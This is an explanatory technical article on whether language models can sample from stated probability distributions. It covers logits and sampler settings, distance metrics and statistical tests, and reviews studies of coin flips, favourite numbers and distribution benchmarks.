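# Whether language models can be made to follow prescribed probability distributions

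## What it means for a language model to obey a stated distribution

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one piece at a time. Software normally picks each piece at random from weighted candidates, so the same prompt can produce different answers, each with some frequency over many runs. Some prompts specify these frequencies, such as "heads" 70% of the time and "tails" otherwise, or a whole number from 1 to 10 with every number equally likely. Current models mostly miss such targets by a wide margin. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) concluded in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* that present models lack a working internal sampler and need outside tools. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, gave existing models much of the ability through training. These results can both be true,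 and whether the failure is a fundamental limit depends on what "fundamental limit" means.

Misaki and Akiba (2025) named and defined the task of probabilistic instruction following in *String Seed of Thought*. A target distribution assigns each of m possible answers a positive probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. An experimenter sends the model the same prompt many times, each time with fresh randomness, reads one answer from each reply and compares the answers' frequencies with the target. These frequencies estimate the induced distribution, which is the probability of the model giving each answer to a fixed prompt at fixed settings. Distributional calibration is agreement between the induced and target distributions.

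A single reply cannot show that a model has failed to follow a stated distribution, because "tails" is an acceptable answer to a coin flip whatever the odds. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that always recommends the same restaurant in a city with hundreds of equally good ones. Each visitor eats well and has no reason to complain, but the other restaurants do, because the model never recommends them.

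### From prompt to answer

Most large language models are transformers, networks that work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, describe the computation in two parts. A deep stack of layers, the backbone, turns the whole context so far into a single list of numbers, the embedding. A matrix, the linear head, then turns the embedding into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

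p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

A sampler, which is ordinary software outside the network, draws one token with these probabilities and appends it to the context. The cycle repeats until the sampler draws an end marker.

Everything before the draw is deterministic, apart from small rounding differences. The AI company Thinking Machines explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that a server processes many users' requests together, and that the size of the group can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounded results. These differences depend on the server's traffic and are unrelated to any probability in the prompt. The transformer therefore only computes the probabilities, and the sampler makes the random choice. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) say in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that this is where the difficulty lies,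 because even a model that can work out the right probabilities for its actions must still make the draw of tokens follow those exact values.

When an answer takes several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Suppose a model must choose uniformly among the integers from 1 to 10, and its vocabulary spells numbers one digit at a time. The first digit must be "1" with probability 0.2, since both 1 and 10 begin with it, and each digit from 2 to 9 with probability 0.1. After a "1", the model must stop or produce "0" with equal probability. Gu and colleagues mention a similar case in which the actions "move left" and "move right" share their first token, so the model chooses between them at the next token.

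Two sampler settings, temperature and top-p, can change the network's probabilities before a token is drawn. Temperature divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, lower values sharpen the distribution, higher values flatten it, and at 0 the sampler takes the token with the highest logit. Top-p restricts the draw to the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and the sampler rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. Zhao and colleagues tested models at temperature 1 and top-p 1, which leave the network's probabilities unchanged. Users cannot always change these settings freely. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page, this Anthropic model of June 2026 accepts only a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of at least 0.99.

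### The simplest case

Consider the instruction "answer 1 with probability 0.7, otherwise 0". Suppose that the model answers at once and that all other tokens have negligible probability. Softmax over the two logits z₁ and z₀ then reduces to

P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₀)))

and only the difference between the logits matters. Setting P(1) to 0.7 gives z₁ − z₀ = ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. At temperature 1, a network that produces this gap obeys the instruction exactly, and a network that produces any other gap does not. A gap of 3 already means 95% ones.

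Even when the gap is correct, the sampler's settings can produce the wrong proportions. With the gap still at 0.85, a temperature of 0.6 gives 80% ones and a temperature of 2 gives 60%. A top-p of 0.6 gives only ones, because "1" alone covers more than 0.6 of the probability and the sampler discards "0".

In a test by Lovering and colleagues, the gap between the logits was far too large. The prompt describes a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, from which someone draws blindly, and the model must fill in the colour. The logits for "red" and "blue" should differ by ln(99/98), about 0.01. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, which corresponds to a gap of about 5.8 if "blue" received the rest.

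A network can output a gap of 0.01 or 0.85 as easily as one of 5.8. Generalizing across prompts is harder. The same weights must convert a stated probability p into the gap ln(p/(1 − p)), whether the prompt gives p as "0.7", "35%" or "99 of 197", and regardless of the two answers' names or order.

When a model writes a chain of thought, meaning intermediate text before the final answer, the induced probability of an answer is the probability of each chain times the probability of the answer after it, summed over all the chains the model might write. Gu and colleagues point out that a chain may already determine the answer before the final token. If a model's chains lead to the answer 1 in 70% of runs, the model meets the target even though a logit gap of 0.85 never appears, and its final logits, read in isolation, would look badly overconfident.

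### Direct and seeded sampling, and the other sense of calibration

The coin above is an example of direct sampling, in which the model answers immediately and the only randomness comes from sampling the answer's tokens. In seeded sampling, the context already contains a random number or string, and the model computes its answer from it by a fixed rule. For example, Gu and colleagues put the number 0.6394… into a prompt that asked for a uniform choice among seven colours. Multiplying that number by seven gives about 4.48, which rounds down to 4, and the colour at position 4, counting from zero, was purple. Purple is the only correct answer under this rule, so the model does not need to spread probability over several colours when it produces the final token.

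The model can also generate the random string itself. In Misaki and Akiba's method, the model first writes an arbitrary string and then, for example, adds up the character codes and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of options. The sampler still supplies the randomness, but over many tokens, and the arithmetic removes much of the bias in each. If each character independently has a 70% chance of having an odd code, the sum of ten codes is odd with a probability within 0.01 percentage points of 50%. Success at seeded sampling is therefore weak evidence that a model can place a probability of 0.7 on a single token.

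In machine learning, "calibration" more often means confidence calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence in its answers and how often they are correct. For example, a model should be right on 80% of the trivia questions it answers with 80% confidence. Trivia questions each have one correct answer, but either colour is an acceptable completion of the marble prompt, and the test is whether the model's probabilities match the numbers in the text. A model could have perfect confidence calibration on trivia and still complete the marble sentence with "red" almost every time.

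### Where the ability matters

Faithful sampling matters wherever a model replaces a random process. Researchers who simulate people with language models need the simulated answers to an opinion survey to have the same distribution as a population's answers. People who build synthetic datasets need attributes to appear in set proportions. For example, Zhao and colleagues requested descriptions of people of whom 50.5% should be female and 12.6% Black, to match US census figures. The correct answers on a multiple-choice test should be spread evenly across A, B, C and D, or candidates can gain an advantage by guessing the most common letter. In some games the best play is a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses moves at random with set probabilities, and an opponent can exploit any departure from those probabilities. Gu and colleagues describe a guard who inspects one of four servers while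 an attacker picks one to attack. If the guard chooses at random with equal probability, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time, the lowest rate the guard can guarantee. If the guard inspects one server in only 5% of rounds, an attacker who notices will attack that server and succeed 95% of the time.

A simple remedy for several of these jobs is to have a program pick the letter or the server with a random number generator and leave the rest to the language model. This works only if someone has already listed the possible answers with their probabilities. Baldelli and colleagues point to requests such as "tell me a random city", where the distribution is implicit and the valid outputs cannot be listed in advance. Gazetteers do list cities, but there is no comparable list of plausible customer complaints or opening lines for a story, so those requests have to rely on the model's own probabilities.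 Such requests also have no exact target to test against, so Baldelli and colleagues trained on textbook distributions and then checked whether the gains carried over to open-ended requests.

### Three meanings of "fundamental limit"

In the strictest sense, a language model cannot obey a stated distribution if no setting of its weights produces the required probabilities. Only a mathematical proof can establish this. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) proves that a model with P parameters and a vocabulary of V tokens can exactly match arbitrary next-token distributions in at most P/(V − 1) contexts. For 8 billion parameters and 150,000 tokens, that is about 53,000 contexts, far fewer than the prompts that people write. However, the theorem applies to distributions with no pattern connecting them. Prompts that state a probability do have a pattern, because the single rule ln(p/(1 − p))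 covers every two-outcome case. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) proves which distributions over whole strings several idealised transformers can express, but these results apply to deployed models only as far as the idealisation holds.

A single set of weights that produces a target distribution, whether built by hand or found by training, disproves the claim that no model can produce it. Even a hundred models that miss the target would not prove the claim, because they are a tiny sample of the possible weights.

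A weaker meaning is that suitable weights exist but training needs a great deal of data, steps or parameters to reach them. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that a network whose embedding has just two dimensions can give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision, however large the vocabulary, but they add that this does not make such weights easy to find. Zucchet and colleagues estimate the difficulty in a simplified model where k next tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible. The number of such distributions that a network of a given size can store is proportional to 1/k, and late in training the remaining error grows roughly in proportion to k, as long as k is small relative to the vocabulary. By this estimate, a fair coin (k = 2) should be much easier to learn than an even spread over a thousand first names. Their model treats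 each context as a separate item to memorise, and they grant that shared structure between contexts can reduce the training needed. The relevant evidence is therefore how error changes with training data, training steps and parameters, for targets with few outcomes and with many, and whether it keeps falling at a practical rate or levels off above zero.

The mildest meaning of the claim that language models cannot follow a stated distribution is that current training does not reward them for it. Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting the network's weights to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then uses instructions, preferences or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Baldelli and colleagues argue that neither stage gives an incentive to match a requested distribution. In post-training, a reward that scores one reply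 at a time gives "heads" the same score however often it comes up, so it does not train the model to say "heads" 70% of the time when asked to. Pretraining does reward accurate probabilities, but they are the probabilities of human text, which Gu and colleagues suspect is why models tend to pick 7 and 42.

An experimenter can test this last meaning by keeping the model's architecture and size fixed, changing its training and measuring again. Baldelli and colleagues did this with 12 models by fine-tuning them, that is, training them briefly on the missing task. The strength of the evidence depends on the test prompts. A model that improves only on prompts from its training set may have memorized those distributions individually. Memorization is a much harder way to explain improvement on a held-out family, a type of distribution, such as the Poisson, that the experimenter kept out of training.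 Such improvement would show that the architecture can represent at least part of a general rule and that a modest amount of training is enough to learn it.

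## How to measure the gap between the stated and the produced distribution

If a model is told to return 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, and 1,000 separate calls produce 900 ones and 100 zeros, the model is plainly biased. Most real cases are less clear, and two competent experimenters can disagree about the same model because they requested samples differently, treated unusable replies differently or made different numbers of calls. A measurement has five steps. The experimenter first fixes the prompt, sampler settings and reasoning mode, then decides how to request the samples, extracts an answer from each reply, computes the distance between the answers' distribution and the target, and compares that distance with what chance alone would produce.

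### Settings and protocol

A produced distribution applies only to the exact prompt used. When Gu and colleagues asked for a uniform choice among five game moves, the favourite was "up", but when they listed the same moves in a different order, the favourites were "left" and "right". It is therefore worth testing several wordings and orders, and reporting each separately because opposite biases can cancel in a pooled total.

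The sampler's settings affect some targets more than others. Gu and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models at the recommended temperature of 0.6. This doesn't distort a uniform target if the network gives all ten digits exactly equal logits, because they stay equal at any temperature. But for the 0.7 coin, it raises the share of ones from 70% to 80%, as in the earlier example, so a temperature of 1 with no truncation is safer. The reasoning mode also has to stay fixed, since the same model can have quite different induced distributions with and without thinking first.

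There are three ways to request the samples. *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (Renda, Hopkins and Carbin, 2023) distinguished single completions of a fixed prompt from a series in which each completion follows the earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues call their versions independent requests, with 1,000 calls for one number each, and batch generation, with one call for 1,000 numbers. Gu and colleagues added sequential requests, separate calls whose prompt lists either all the previous answers or only the last one. These are slow because the calls have to run one after another.

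Estimating the induced distribution, as defined earlier, requires independent requests. In a batch, each answer has a different context because it follows the earlier answers, so a model that has written too few zeros can write more later. Zhao and colleagues found that models match the prescribed distribution better in batches than in independent requests. This helps someone who needs a list of 1,000 numbers, but not when 1,000 users each ask a chatbot for one.

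### Invalid answers

Some replies contain no usable answer, because the model refuses, writes a program instead or gives a number outside the permitted range. If the coin prompt produces 420 ones, 180 zeros and 400 such replies, an analyst who drops the 400 will find exactly 70% ones among the rest and report a perfect match.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, define an extra outcome for invalid replies and give it a target probability of 0. By that definition, the model above has a large error because 40% of its replies are invalid. In their test results, however, they leave invalid replies out of the distance and report the invalid rate separately. Renda and colleagues also compute the error on valid answers only, and report the share of valid answers separately as "containment".

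Retrying after an invalid reply has much the same effect as dropping the reply. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 448 sampling problems, calls the model again when a reply has no valid answer and skips that run after five failures. This measures the distribution among valid answers only, so a model that fails half the time can still score well.

The distance between the two distributions is hard to interpret without the share of replies that were valid. This matters most in comparisons, because a change that brings the valid answers closer to the stated distribution may also make them rarer. One of the two training methods of Baldelli and colleagues spread correct answers more evenly across A, B, C and D for most models, but for seven of the 12 it lowered the share of replies that were usable multiple-choice questions.

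### Three distances

Write p for the model's distribution and q for the target. The total variation distance is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the stated and produced probabilities. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of outcomes. If a coin should give ones with probability 0.7 but gives 900 ones in 1,000 draws, the distance is ½(|0.9 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.3|) = 0.2. If 400 of a model's 1,000 replies are invalid and the rest match the stated distribution, the distance is 0.4 when invalid replies count as an outcome and 0 when the analyst drops them.

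The Wasserstein-1 distance also takes account of how far apart the answers are. It uses the cumulative distribution function F(x), the probability of an answer no greater than x:

W₁(p, q) = ∫ |F_p(x) − F_q(x)| dx

On the coin, the two functions differ by 0.2 everywhere between 0 and 1, so W₁ is also 0.2. If the two answers were 0 and 10, W₁ would be 2 and TV would still be 0.2. If the target is uniform over the whole numbers from 1 to 10, a model that gives only the odd numbers, equally often, has a TV of 0.5, and so does a model that gives only 1 to 5, equally often. Their W₁ distances are 0.5 and 2.5, because half the probability has to move one step in the first case and five steps in the second. W₁ has no meaning for colours or names, because they have no positions on a number line.

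KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

The KL divergence for the coin is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.116, with the model's distribution first, and about 0.154 with the target first. Zhao and colleagues put the model first and estimate the divergence from histograms, so their result depends partly on the width of the histogram bins. Baldelli and colleagues put the target first, which makes the divergence infinite if the model gives zero probability to a possible answer. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so the divergence is finite when calculated from logits, but when estimated from samples it can be infinite just because a rare answer did not come up.

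W₁ also has a weakness, because a single extreme sample can dominate it. To compute it from N samples, Baldelli and colleagues sort the samples and average each one's distance from the corresponding point of the target. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for draws from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, which almost never exceed 5, one reply was of order 10³¹. The W₁ for that prompt, divided by the width of the target's central 90%, was 1.4 × 10²⁸. One bad reply in 1,000 can add at most 0.001 to TV. Baldelli and colleagues report the median over distribution families, which keeps most such cases from affecting the overall score. Extreme samples still roughly double the score of the untrained GPT-OSS-20B, so part of the measured benefit of training that model comes from removing a few of them.

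### Telling bias from noise

A perfect sampler would rarely return exactly 700 ones in 1,000 calls. The standard error of the observed share is √(0.7 × 0.3/1000), about 1.4 percentage points, so 95% of the sampler's runs would contain between roughly 67% and 73% ones. The model with 90% ones is almost 14 standard errors above the 70% target.

Because of this noise, even a perfect sampler has a positive measured distance, which depends heavily on the number of possible answers. With 1,000 draws, a perfect sampler's average TV is about 0.01 for the coin, 0.04 for ten equally likely digits and 0.37 for a thousand equally likely names, about 37% of which never come up. Raw TV values for different targets are therefore not comparable. Arabi and colleagues subtract the perfect sampler's average from the measured TV to get the excess TV. An excess TV of zero means the model does as well as a perfect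 sampler does on average, but the subtraction understates large errors. A model that always gives the same one of the thousand names has a true TV of 0.999 and an excess TV of about 0.63.

Statistical tests deal with noise in another way. The chi-square test suits answers that fall into categories. If category j comes up O_j times and a perfect sampler would average E_j, the statistic is

χ² = Σ (O_j − E_j)²/E_j

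For the coin this is 200²/700 + 200²/300, about 190. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test suits continuous numbers, and its statistic is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves of the samples and the target:

D = max |F_samples(x) − F_target(x)|

Each statistic has a p-value, the probability that a perfect sampler would produce a value at least as large. The model fails if the p-value is below a threshold chosen in advance. At a threshold of 1%, the coin fails whenever χ² exceeds 6.6. Zhao and colleagues use this pair of tests, and so does *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026).

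The KS test can be more lenient than it looks. Zhao and colleagues compare 1,000 model samples with 1,000 reference draws from ordinary software. Because the reference draws are also noisy, the gap needed to fail a model at the 1% level rises from about 0.05 to about 0.07. The usual p-value also assumes a continuous target, so too few models fail on discrete targets such as coin flips and dice rolls.

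### Why passing depends on the number of calls

A model can pass a test because it is accurate or because the sample was too small. The number of calls needed to detect a bias of size δ in a coin with probability p is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p)/δ²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% threshold and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that the test catches the bias in 80% of experiments. For p = 0.7:

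| True bias | Calls needed for 80% power | Chance of detection with 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 165 | nearly 100% |
| 5 points | about 660 | about 93% |
| 2 points | about 4,100 | about 28% |
| 1 point | about 16,500 | about 11% |

A model that answers "1" 72% of the time will usually pass the test with 1,000 calls. At the 1% significance threshold that Zhao and colleagues use, 80% power would take about 6,100 calls.

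With enough calls, any imperfect sampler fails a χ² test. A model with a 2-point bias has a χ² of about 190 in 100,000 calls, the same as a model with a 20-point bias in 1,000. The p-values are equally tiny, although the smaller bias would be harmless in many uses. It is more informative to report the distance with its margin of error, which for the coin is 20 points, give or take about 2. Showing that a gap is small requires an equivalence test, which a model passes only if the data rule out a large gap.

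*UnpredictaBench* shows how the result depends on sample size. Its metric, KS@N, is the share of problems on which N samples from the model pass a KS test against 10,000 reference draws. The best model passes 77% of the problems at N = 20 and 33% at N = 100, while a true random generator passes all of them at every N. At N = 1 every model passes, but no model could fail, because the lowest p-value that one answer can get against 10,000 draws is about 0.0002 and the threshold is 0.0001. The N = 1 result therefore doesn't confirm that every model can produce a plausible value, although Abaskohi and colleagues read it that way.

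Even at N = 100, a model fails the test only if the gap between the curves exceeds about 0.22. The coin that produces 90% ones instead of 70% has a gap of about 0.2, so it would usually pass. A high KS@100 score is therefore only weak evidence of accuracy, although a low score is strong evidence of failure.

The choice of threshold can also change the pass rate. In the batch tests of Zhao and colleagues, Kimi-K2 passes 13% of the distributions at a threshold of 5%, 20% at 1% and 33% at 0.5%. For independent requests, the errors are so large that no model's pass rate changes with the threshold.

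Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of samples from 50 to 2,000 and concluded that accuracy falls as the number grows. This is possible for batches, since the model can drift further over a longer list, but not for independent requests to a fixed model, because no call affects another. Their formula gives the expected error as a constant bias plus noise that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The gradual rise in W₁ they saw in independent requests probably comes from chance or from a change in the service between calls.

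### Order within a sequence

Distances and tests of this kind depend only on how often each answer comes up. If a batch repeats the digits 0 to 9 in order a hundred times, every digit appears exactly 100 times and χ² is 0, the best possible score, even though the next digit is always predictable. That score is too good, since 1,000 truly random digits come out exactly even less than once in a trillion runs.

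Autocorrelation can reveal patterns in the order of a model's answers. The autocorrelation at lag k is the correlation between each answer and the answer k places earlier, and it is close to zero for independent draws. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) uses the standard limits of ±1.96/√n, which are about ±0.06 for 1,000 answers. The autocorrelation at around one lag in 20 will fall outside these limits by chance.

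Gu and colleagues measured autocorrelation in Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, on uniform digits from 0 to 9:

- With all previous answers in the prompt, the correlations were small but negative at lags 1 to 10. The model tended to jump away from the numbers it had just given.
- With only the last answer in the prompt, the correlations were strong and changed sign at every lag, as the model jumped back and forth between low digits (1 and 2) and 7.
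- In batches, the values could repeat every ten places, much like the artificial example above.

Batches also often contained the wrong number of values. When Gu and colleagues ran the same batch prompt many times, the first and second values did not follow the target distribution. In batches of Gaussian numbers, the first value always fell within a very narrow range. Someone who uses only the first few values of each batch would therefore get a much worse sample than the overall histogram suggests.

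Dependence between answers also distorts the test results. If the correlation between neighbouring answers is ρ and decays geometrically with distance, n answers carry about as much information about the mean as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 333 independent ones, and an accurate model is more likely to fail by chance. With ρ = −0.2, they are equivalent to 1,500, because the answers balance out faster than independent ones would, and a biased model passes more easily. Passing a chi-square or KS test with a batch of answers is therefore not comparable to passing it with answers from independent requests.

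Designers of random number generators have long tested order separately from frequency. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) lists the serial test, which examines consecutive numbers, and the gap test, which examines the intervals between appearances of a value. *FLIPS* (2026), which identifies language models by the pseudo-random sequences they write, measures the switching rate, the share of neighbouring answers that differ. For independent flips of a coin with a 70% chance of heads, this rate should be 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%.

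A similar problem arises when each sample has several parts. Zhao and colleagues asked three models for batches of number pairs (X, Y) from a Gaussian distribution with correlation 0.5. All three passed when Y was tested alone but failed when Y was tested only among the pairs where X was positive.

### When logits can replace sampling

An experimenter who can read the model's probabilities may not need to draw samples. Renda and colleagues computed the probability of each two-digit decimal from 0.00 to 0.99. Arabi and colleagues did the same for targets with at most 12 outcomes, and found a median total variation distance of 0.37 in a small Qwen model before training. This method has no sampling noise, so it can detect a 1-point bias without 16,500 calls.

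The method requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial services do not give, and a set of answers small enough to list. The experimenter must multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, including the end marker, then add the results for all spellings that count as the same answer, such as "heads" and "Heads". Unless the sampler runs at temperature 1 without truncation, the calculation must also include its settings. Rescaling the probabilities of the valid answers to sum to 1, as Gu and colleagues do with the ten digits, hides invalid replies just as dropping them does.

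When the model answers directly, the sampler draws from exactly the probabilities that the logits give, so logits and samples have to agree. Abaskohi and colleagues found a close match for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, and called it "not trivially expected", but the match is mainly a useful check that the parser and the settings are right.

When a model reasons before answering, its final logits no longer give the distribution of its answers across runs, because they may only reflect a choice already made during the reasoning. Gu and colleagues therefore turned reasoning off before reading the logits, so their measurements cover only direct answers. To measure the distribution with reasoning on, an experimenter can sample many reasoning traces and average the final probabilities. But if the answer is already fixed by the end of every trace, averaging over 1,000 traces is no more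 precise than counting 1,000 sampled answers.

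## What current models do when asked for a random draw

The first tests date from 2023, when Renda and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 and Codex, two OpenAI systems, for uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The histograms of their 510 and 200 answers, respectively, were clearly uneven. The researchers also examined the probabilities that Meta's LLaMA models assigned to possible answers when the prompt included up to ten genuine random draws as examples. With many examples, the largest models came close to uniform. A harder task used short sentences from a small grammar with a stated probability for each word, and every model struggled to do better than a distribution chosen at random.

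In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) gave each model the instruction "Flip a fair coin" at least 100 times. At temperature 1, the share of heads ranged from 81% for Qwen to 100% for Gemma and two versions of Llama. People also favor heads, and about 80% of them start an imagined series of flips with it. When the models listed 20 flips, more than 94% of the lists began with heads, and Llama 3 opened 97% of its lists with heads, tails, heads, heads.

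Lovering and colleagues examined the token probabilities directly. They built 165,000 variants of the marble prompt described earlier, changing the numbers, colours and order to see what affected each model's probabilities. GPT-4o-mini often put its probability on the colour mentioned first, whatever the numbers, while Llama-3.1-8B often favoured the colour mentioned second. Other models almost always picked the more numerous colour.

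### Eleven models and fifteen distributions

Zhao and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026, with 11 models and 15 distributions. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and several open-weight ones. The distributions fell into three tiers of difficulty, from a coin with probability 0.7 to distributions with heavy tails or several parameters. Each model produced 1,000 samples from each distribution in a batch and another 1,000 through independent requests. A set of samples passed if the chi-square or KS test didn't reject it at the 1% level.

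In batches, the median model passed one of the 15 distributions, or 7%. GPT-4o did best with six, and three models passed none. With independent requests, Llama 4 Scout passed one distribution, the 0.7 coin, and the other 10 models passed none. Errors on the uniform distribution were typically about ten times larger with independent requests than in batches.

The size of the errors is more informative than the pass rates. On the coin, a program that always answers 1 has a W₁ of 0.30. Six of the 11 models scored 0.31 or 0.32, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.29. The scores above 0.30 probably arose because Zhao and colleagues compared the answers with 1,000 reference draws, about 68% of which happened to be ones. These models had almost certainly stopped varying their answer.

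The same check works for the other targets. If a program always returns the number c, its W₁ is the average distance between c and a draw from the target. Computing this for a few of the 15 distributions and setting it beside the reported errors for independent requests gives:

| Target | Fixed answer | W₁ of the fixed answer | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, p = 0.7 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
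| Gaussian, mean 0, s.d. 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Poisson, mean 5 | 5 | 1.75 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 2 | 1.50 | 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Gamma(2, 2) | 2 | 2.41 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Weibull(1.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Qwen3-32B's errors match those of the fixed answers almost exactly. Apart from the coin, each of those answers is a parameter stated in the prompt, so the model seems to have copied a number from the question in nearly every call. The Beta error of 1.5 supports this, because a Beta distribution only produces values between 0 and 1, and an error that large requires answers outside that range. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o do vary their numerical answers, but too little or in the wrong places, so a pass rate of 0% can result from quite different failures.

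Zhao and colleagues also conclude that sampling gets worse as distributions become more complex, but their evidence for this is weaker. W₁ is in the units of the target, so a wider distribution gives a larger W₁ for an equally bad sampler, and the third tier contains most of the wide distributions. Dividing GPT-5.2's errors by each target's standard deviation reverses the claimed trend, giving 0.52 to 0.70 in the easiest tier and 0.34 to 0.57 in the hardest. These figures exclude the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The true W₁ between it and any finite set of answers is infinite, and the finite values in the study depend on which extreme numbers the reference sample contained. The batch pass rates don't fall steadily either. Across all models, they are 11 of 33 in the first tier, 1 of 44 in the second and 6 of 88 in the third. The three simplest targets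 are clearly easier in batches, but the results show little beyond that.

### Whether the error can grow with the number of calls

Zhao and colleagues made up to 2,000 independent requests to DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 for the Gaussian and the coin, and saw the upward drift in W₁ mentioned earlier. But a short proof shows that, for a fixed sampler, the expected error can't rise with the number of requests, N.

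Take N + 1 independent answers and leave out one at a time. This gives N + 1 smaller samples of N answers each, and the cumulative curve of the full sample is the average of their curves. W₁ is the area between a sample's curve and the target's, and such an area is convex, meaning that the average of several curves is never further from the target than the curves are on average. Therefore

W₁(all N + 1 answers) ≤ average of W₁(the N answers left after removing one)

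Each of the smaller samples has the same distribution as an ordinary run of N calls, so taking expectations on both sides gives E(N + 1) ≤ E(N), where E(N) is the expected error after N calls. The expected error therefore never rises as N grows, however biased the sampler is.

The drift must have another explanation, and there are at least three candidates. The simplest is chance, because the result describes an average over many runs, while each curve in the study comes from a single run. DeepSeek-V3.2 had an error of 0.12 on the coin, which means about 82% ones. After 50 calls, the standard error of that share is more than 5 percentage points, so a single run can easily start with an error of 0.07 and climb to 0.12 as the noise shrinks.

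Rare extreme answers could produce a more systematic rise. If one reply in 1,000 is wrong by 100, such replies add about 0.1 to the expected W₁ at every N, but only 5% of runs with 50 calls contain one, compared with 86% of runs with 2,000. The typical run therefore gets worse as N grows, even though the expected error doesn't. This could affect the Gaussian but not the coin, where every valid answer is 0 or 1.

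The third possible explanation is that the sampler changed during the experiment, for example because the provider changed the model or its settings. Shuffling the saved answers would help distinguish these explanations. By the same convexity argument, the curve averaged over many shuffles of the same 2,000 answers can't rise. If the original curve rises far more than individual shuffled curves do, the order of the calls matters and the service probably changed.

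### Favourite answers, wording and temperature

Gu and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models and two Gemini models for uniform digits, uniform numbers between 0 and 1, and Gaussian numbers, making 1,024 independent calls per target. The outputs differed significantly from the target distribution for every model and target, and the largest of the 12 p-values was about 10⁻⁴². The models returned certain numbers far too often, such as 7, 42 or values near the middle of the range. When asked for Gaussian numbers, some models returned values about half a standard deviation either side of the mean more often than the mean itself.

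Other experiments found similar favourites in other models. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, asked six models for a single number 75,600 times in total, across seven languages. The most common answers were 3 and 4 for the range 1 to 5, 5 and 7 for 1 to 10, and 37, 47 and 73 for 1 to 100. The 2026 paper *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* also found that 3 and 7 were favourites in most of its 33 combinations of instruction-tuned model and test condition, but for the range 1 to 100, 42 was the favourite in more combinations than any other number.

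When a prompt rules out a model's most common answer, the responses concentrate on another one. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a uniformly random integer from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they added "Do not pick 42", it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

One study also swapped the probabilities between options, a test that most studies leave out. On a 70/30 choice between A and B, GPT-4o answered A every time, and after the swap it answered B every time. The model was therefore using the probabilities in the prompt rather than always favoring A. When the target put half the probability on option 1, half on option 5 and none on the three between, GPT-4o avoided the zero-probability options but gave option 1 in every call instead of splitting its answers between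 1 and 5.

In other tests the answer depended on details that should be irrelevant, such as the order of the options in the game-move experiment described earlier. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that mentioning tails before heads raised the share of Qwen's lists that began with heads from 47% to 91%, but lowered it from 76% to 50% for GPT-3.5. Because the direction of the effect varies between models, a user can't correct for it with a general rule about which option to put first.

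Several groups tried raising the temperature as a remedy. Gu and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 2, along with top-p and top-k, a setting that keeps only the k most likely tokens. The p-values for uniform targets stayed near zero, and the highest for Gaussian targets was 7 × 10⁻⁸. Temperatures up to 10 also failed, and the models increasingly broke the answer format or returned enormous numbers. Zhao and colleagues tried four temperatures with GPT-4o and Gemma 3. With independent requests, one of the 120 combinations of model, target and temperature passed, and its target was the Cauchy distribution.

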